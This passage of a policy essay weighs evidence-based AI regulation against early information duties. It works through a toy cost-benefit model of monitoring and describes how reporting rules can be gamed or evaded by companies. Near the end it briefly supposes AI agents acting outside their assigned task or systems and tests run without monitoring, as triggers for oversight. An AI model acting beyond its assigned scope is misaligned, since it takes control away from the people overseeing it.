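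In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a response to an argument that AI's emergent capabilities justify restrictions on what companies can release. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology who disagrees with the essay, summarises three of its objections: such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

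That reluctance is a practical weakness in their position, because a government that chooses resilience over restrictions and then doesn't fund it has neither. Resilience also works better for some harms than others. Backups can restore a hospital's files after an outage but can't help a patient who died during it. Defenders also need some of the same information as regulators, because they have to decide what to strengthen.

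### What a high standard of evidence does to the evidence

Others want rules to follow the evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in 2024, he called for an approach grounded in evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors took the more limited position that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They proposed cataloguing the risks, studying the marginal risk of each, cataloguing possible policies, and planning which to use in which conditions.

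There are good reasons for this view. A law written for the wrong danger can take up money and attention for years. Officials who must show their evidence also find it harder to favour a company, or to ban something just because it frightens people.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can stop governments from getting it. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner.

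They add that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also mislead. The Challenger space shuttle flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below about 28%, by the method behind the rule of three.

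Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used calls for more research to put off regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison with AI is only partly fair, because tobacco companies were disputing evidence of deaths that had already happened, and there is no such evidence for an AI catastrophe. The ozone layer is a better comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction prompted people to check. A threat model for AI can also prompt people to check, if somebody has access to the evidence that would test it.

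Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and documenting how a developer would shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the UK and the US had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. California's law has since added several of the others.

The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though according to Casper and colleagues it did not say how regulators should bring them about. The two sides disagree mainly over whether governments should make companies provide information before anyone has shown that the danger is serious.

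### What early monitoring might be worth

A small model with invented numbers shows what that disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance of a serious risk, L the loss that people could avoid if they detected it in time, and d the chance that they do. If early monitoring raises d from d₀ to d₁, its expected benefit is:

p × L × (d₁ − d₀)

Suppose p is 0.1, L is 1,000, and the chance of detection without early monitoring is 0.3. If officials track the right things and raise that chance to 0.6, the benefit is 0.1 × 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 30. If they track the wrong things and raise it only to 0.35, the benefit is 5. If early monitoring costs an extra 20, it is worthwhile only in the first case.

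| Situation | Benefit | Benefit minus cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials track the right things | 30 | +10 |
| Officials track the wrong things | 5 | −15 |
| Officials track the right things, but people act on only half of the warnings | 15 | −5 |
| Officials track the right things, but the chance of the risk is 0.01 | 3 | −17 |
| Officials track the wrong things, but the chance of the risk is 0.5 | 25 | +5 |

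In the original example, officials would need to be at least 60% confident that they have chosen well for early monitoring to break even. Detection isn't enough, as the third row and OpenAI's response in June show.

Officials can also use the model to compare acting now with waiting. Suppose they are only 50% confident in their choice. Starting now has an expected value of −2.5. If they wait a year, learn exactly what to track, and a tenth of the risk comes during that year, the benefit is 27 and the net value is +7, so they should wait. But suppose models become harder to monitor in the meantime, so that even the right measures raise the chance of detection only to 0.45. The benefit then falls to 13.5 and the net value of waiting to −6.5, which is worse than the −2.5 from starting now.

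A small trial may then be the best choice. If it costs 3 and quickly shows whether the measures work, officials can expand the measures if they do and drop them if they don't. They gain 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 2 after subtracting the cost of the trial. Whittlestone and Clark recommended small pilot projects in 2021 for more practical reasons, and Collingridge would probably have approved of them because they are easy to correct.

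Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating p, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model of the danger, so forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The costs and benefits of each policy are also uncertain, and sometimes it isn't even clear whether an effect would be good or bad. They are right that a government shouldn't plug in a forecaster's guess and treat the answer as a decision, since the fourth row shows how much the answer depends on p. The model is more useful for deciding what to find out. Researchers may never agree on p, but they can plant known dangers and test how well a monitoring method detects them, as Kaur and others recommend.

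### Gathering information first

Many proposals now call for duties to provide information first and decisions about restrictions later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, says that policymakers can greatly help research by setting up reporting that generates evidence from frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes a related case for *Radical Optionality*, its term for governments building the capacity to respond to a broad range of futures. The argument assumes that there is a real possibility that AI will, within ten years, change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, that how it will do so is profoundly uncertain, and that some government oversight will inevitably be needed.

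People can support information duties without accepting all of those assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build technical expertise even though they expect AI to change society much more slowly. This makes the approach politically attractive. It also follows Collingridge's advice, since a reporting rule is easier to reverse than a ban.

It only partly solves the problem of not knowing what to observe. Croy's objection still applies, because somebody has to decide what goes on the form. But some records are useful for many purposes. Before there was any smog to measure, a government in 1908 could have counted cars and recorded what was in their fuel. Scientists who later suspected lead would then have had decades of figures. Even without knowing which disaster to expect from AI, officials might collect similar records of which systems each company's agents can reach, which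 tests ran without monitoring, and every time an agent acted outside its assigned task.

The approach does much less about the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. By the time the information is convincing, businesses may depend on the technology and lobby to protect it. Better evidence can help a government overcome that lobbying, but the government still can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Postponing restrictions is therefore most reasonable when later restrictions would still work. A short compulsory delay for testing is easier to justify when they wouldn't, such as when a company is about to publish the weights of a much more capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to oppose a ban on open models, but those reasons are much weaker as objections to a delay of a few weeks.

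Parson similarly concludes from earlier technologies that if governments adopt controls while they know little, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. Parson accepts that this would shift power from elected legislators to technical experts. A legislature could limit that shift by setting the purpose of the rules itself and leaving only the measurements to experts.

### How information rules can go wrong

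A poor measure can last long after officials adopt it. Genus and Stirling describe how one scientist, Kehoe, became the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and how his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Compute thresholds are useful now, but companies will plan around them, lawyers will write contracts that cite them, and officials may likewise keep them after they stop identifying the most dangerous models. One protection is to make every threshold expire after two years unless officials can justify renewing it.

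Official definitions can also leave out the events that matter. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. Its other examples, from May and June 2026, are an incident involving RubyGems and a breach of an Australian government health portal. If the official count is zero because nothing met the definition, policymakers may conclude that there is no problem.

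Companies will also try to do well on whatever regulators measure. If a law makes the hospital test important, a developer could train its model not to break into networks like the hospital's. The score might fall from 40 to 10 while the model remained just as able to break into a bank. The secret, frequently updated tests that Sarma and colleagues recommend would make this harder.

A company may instead avoid creating the evidence, as GovAI warned. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that businesses should be careful about what their engineers put in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use it in court. They would therefore require documentation and let courts compare a developer's records with its peers', so having no records would itself count against a company.

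Large companies may also overwhelm regulators with information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of what they submit to gain control over a regulator's decisions. A 2,000-page report could satisfy every disclosure rule but still leave officials dependent on the company to explain it. Governments should either have enough experts to review the information they require or require less of it.

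Small developers have the opposite problem. If the required reports cost $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor fear, among other things, that rules meant only to inform the government could help the largest companies by driving out their competitors. Casper and colleagues consider the extra paperwork from a registration rule practically negligible compared with the risks. Their argument is convincing for a short form but less so for a full outside audit. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want the closest scrutiny to fall on the few most powerful systems, with little bureaucracy for small, predictable ones. As cheaper models become more capable, officials will need a way to move a developer from the short form to the audit without treating every small company as a threat.

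Some critics fear that reporting rules will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. An equal concern is that a government could collect reports for years without acting, treating each one as a reason to wait for the next, much as the tobacco industry kept asking for more studies.

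To prevent this, governments could say in advance which findings would lead them to act. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose that companies make similar commitments, and Bommasani's group wanted a plan that matches policies to conditions, which would do much the same for governments. For example, if two independent teams show that a model can break into well-defended hospital networks, a law might require its developer to prove that its safeguards work before releasing the model. To cover dangers that nobody has named, the law could also let officials pause a test or a release for 30 days if an AI agent has acted outside its assigned systems and the developer can't explain why.
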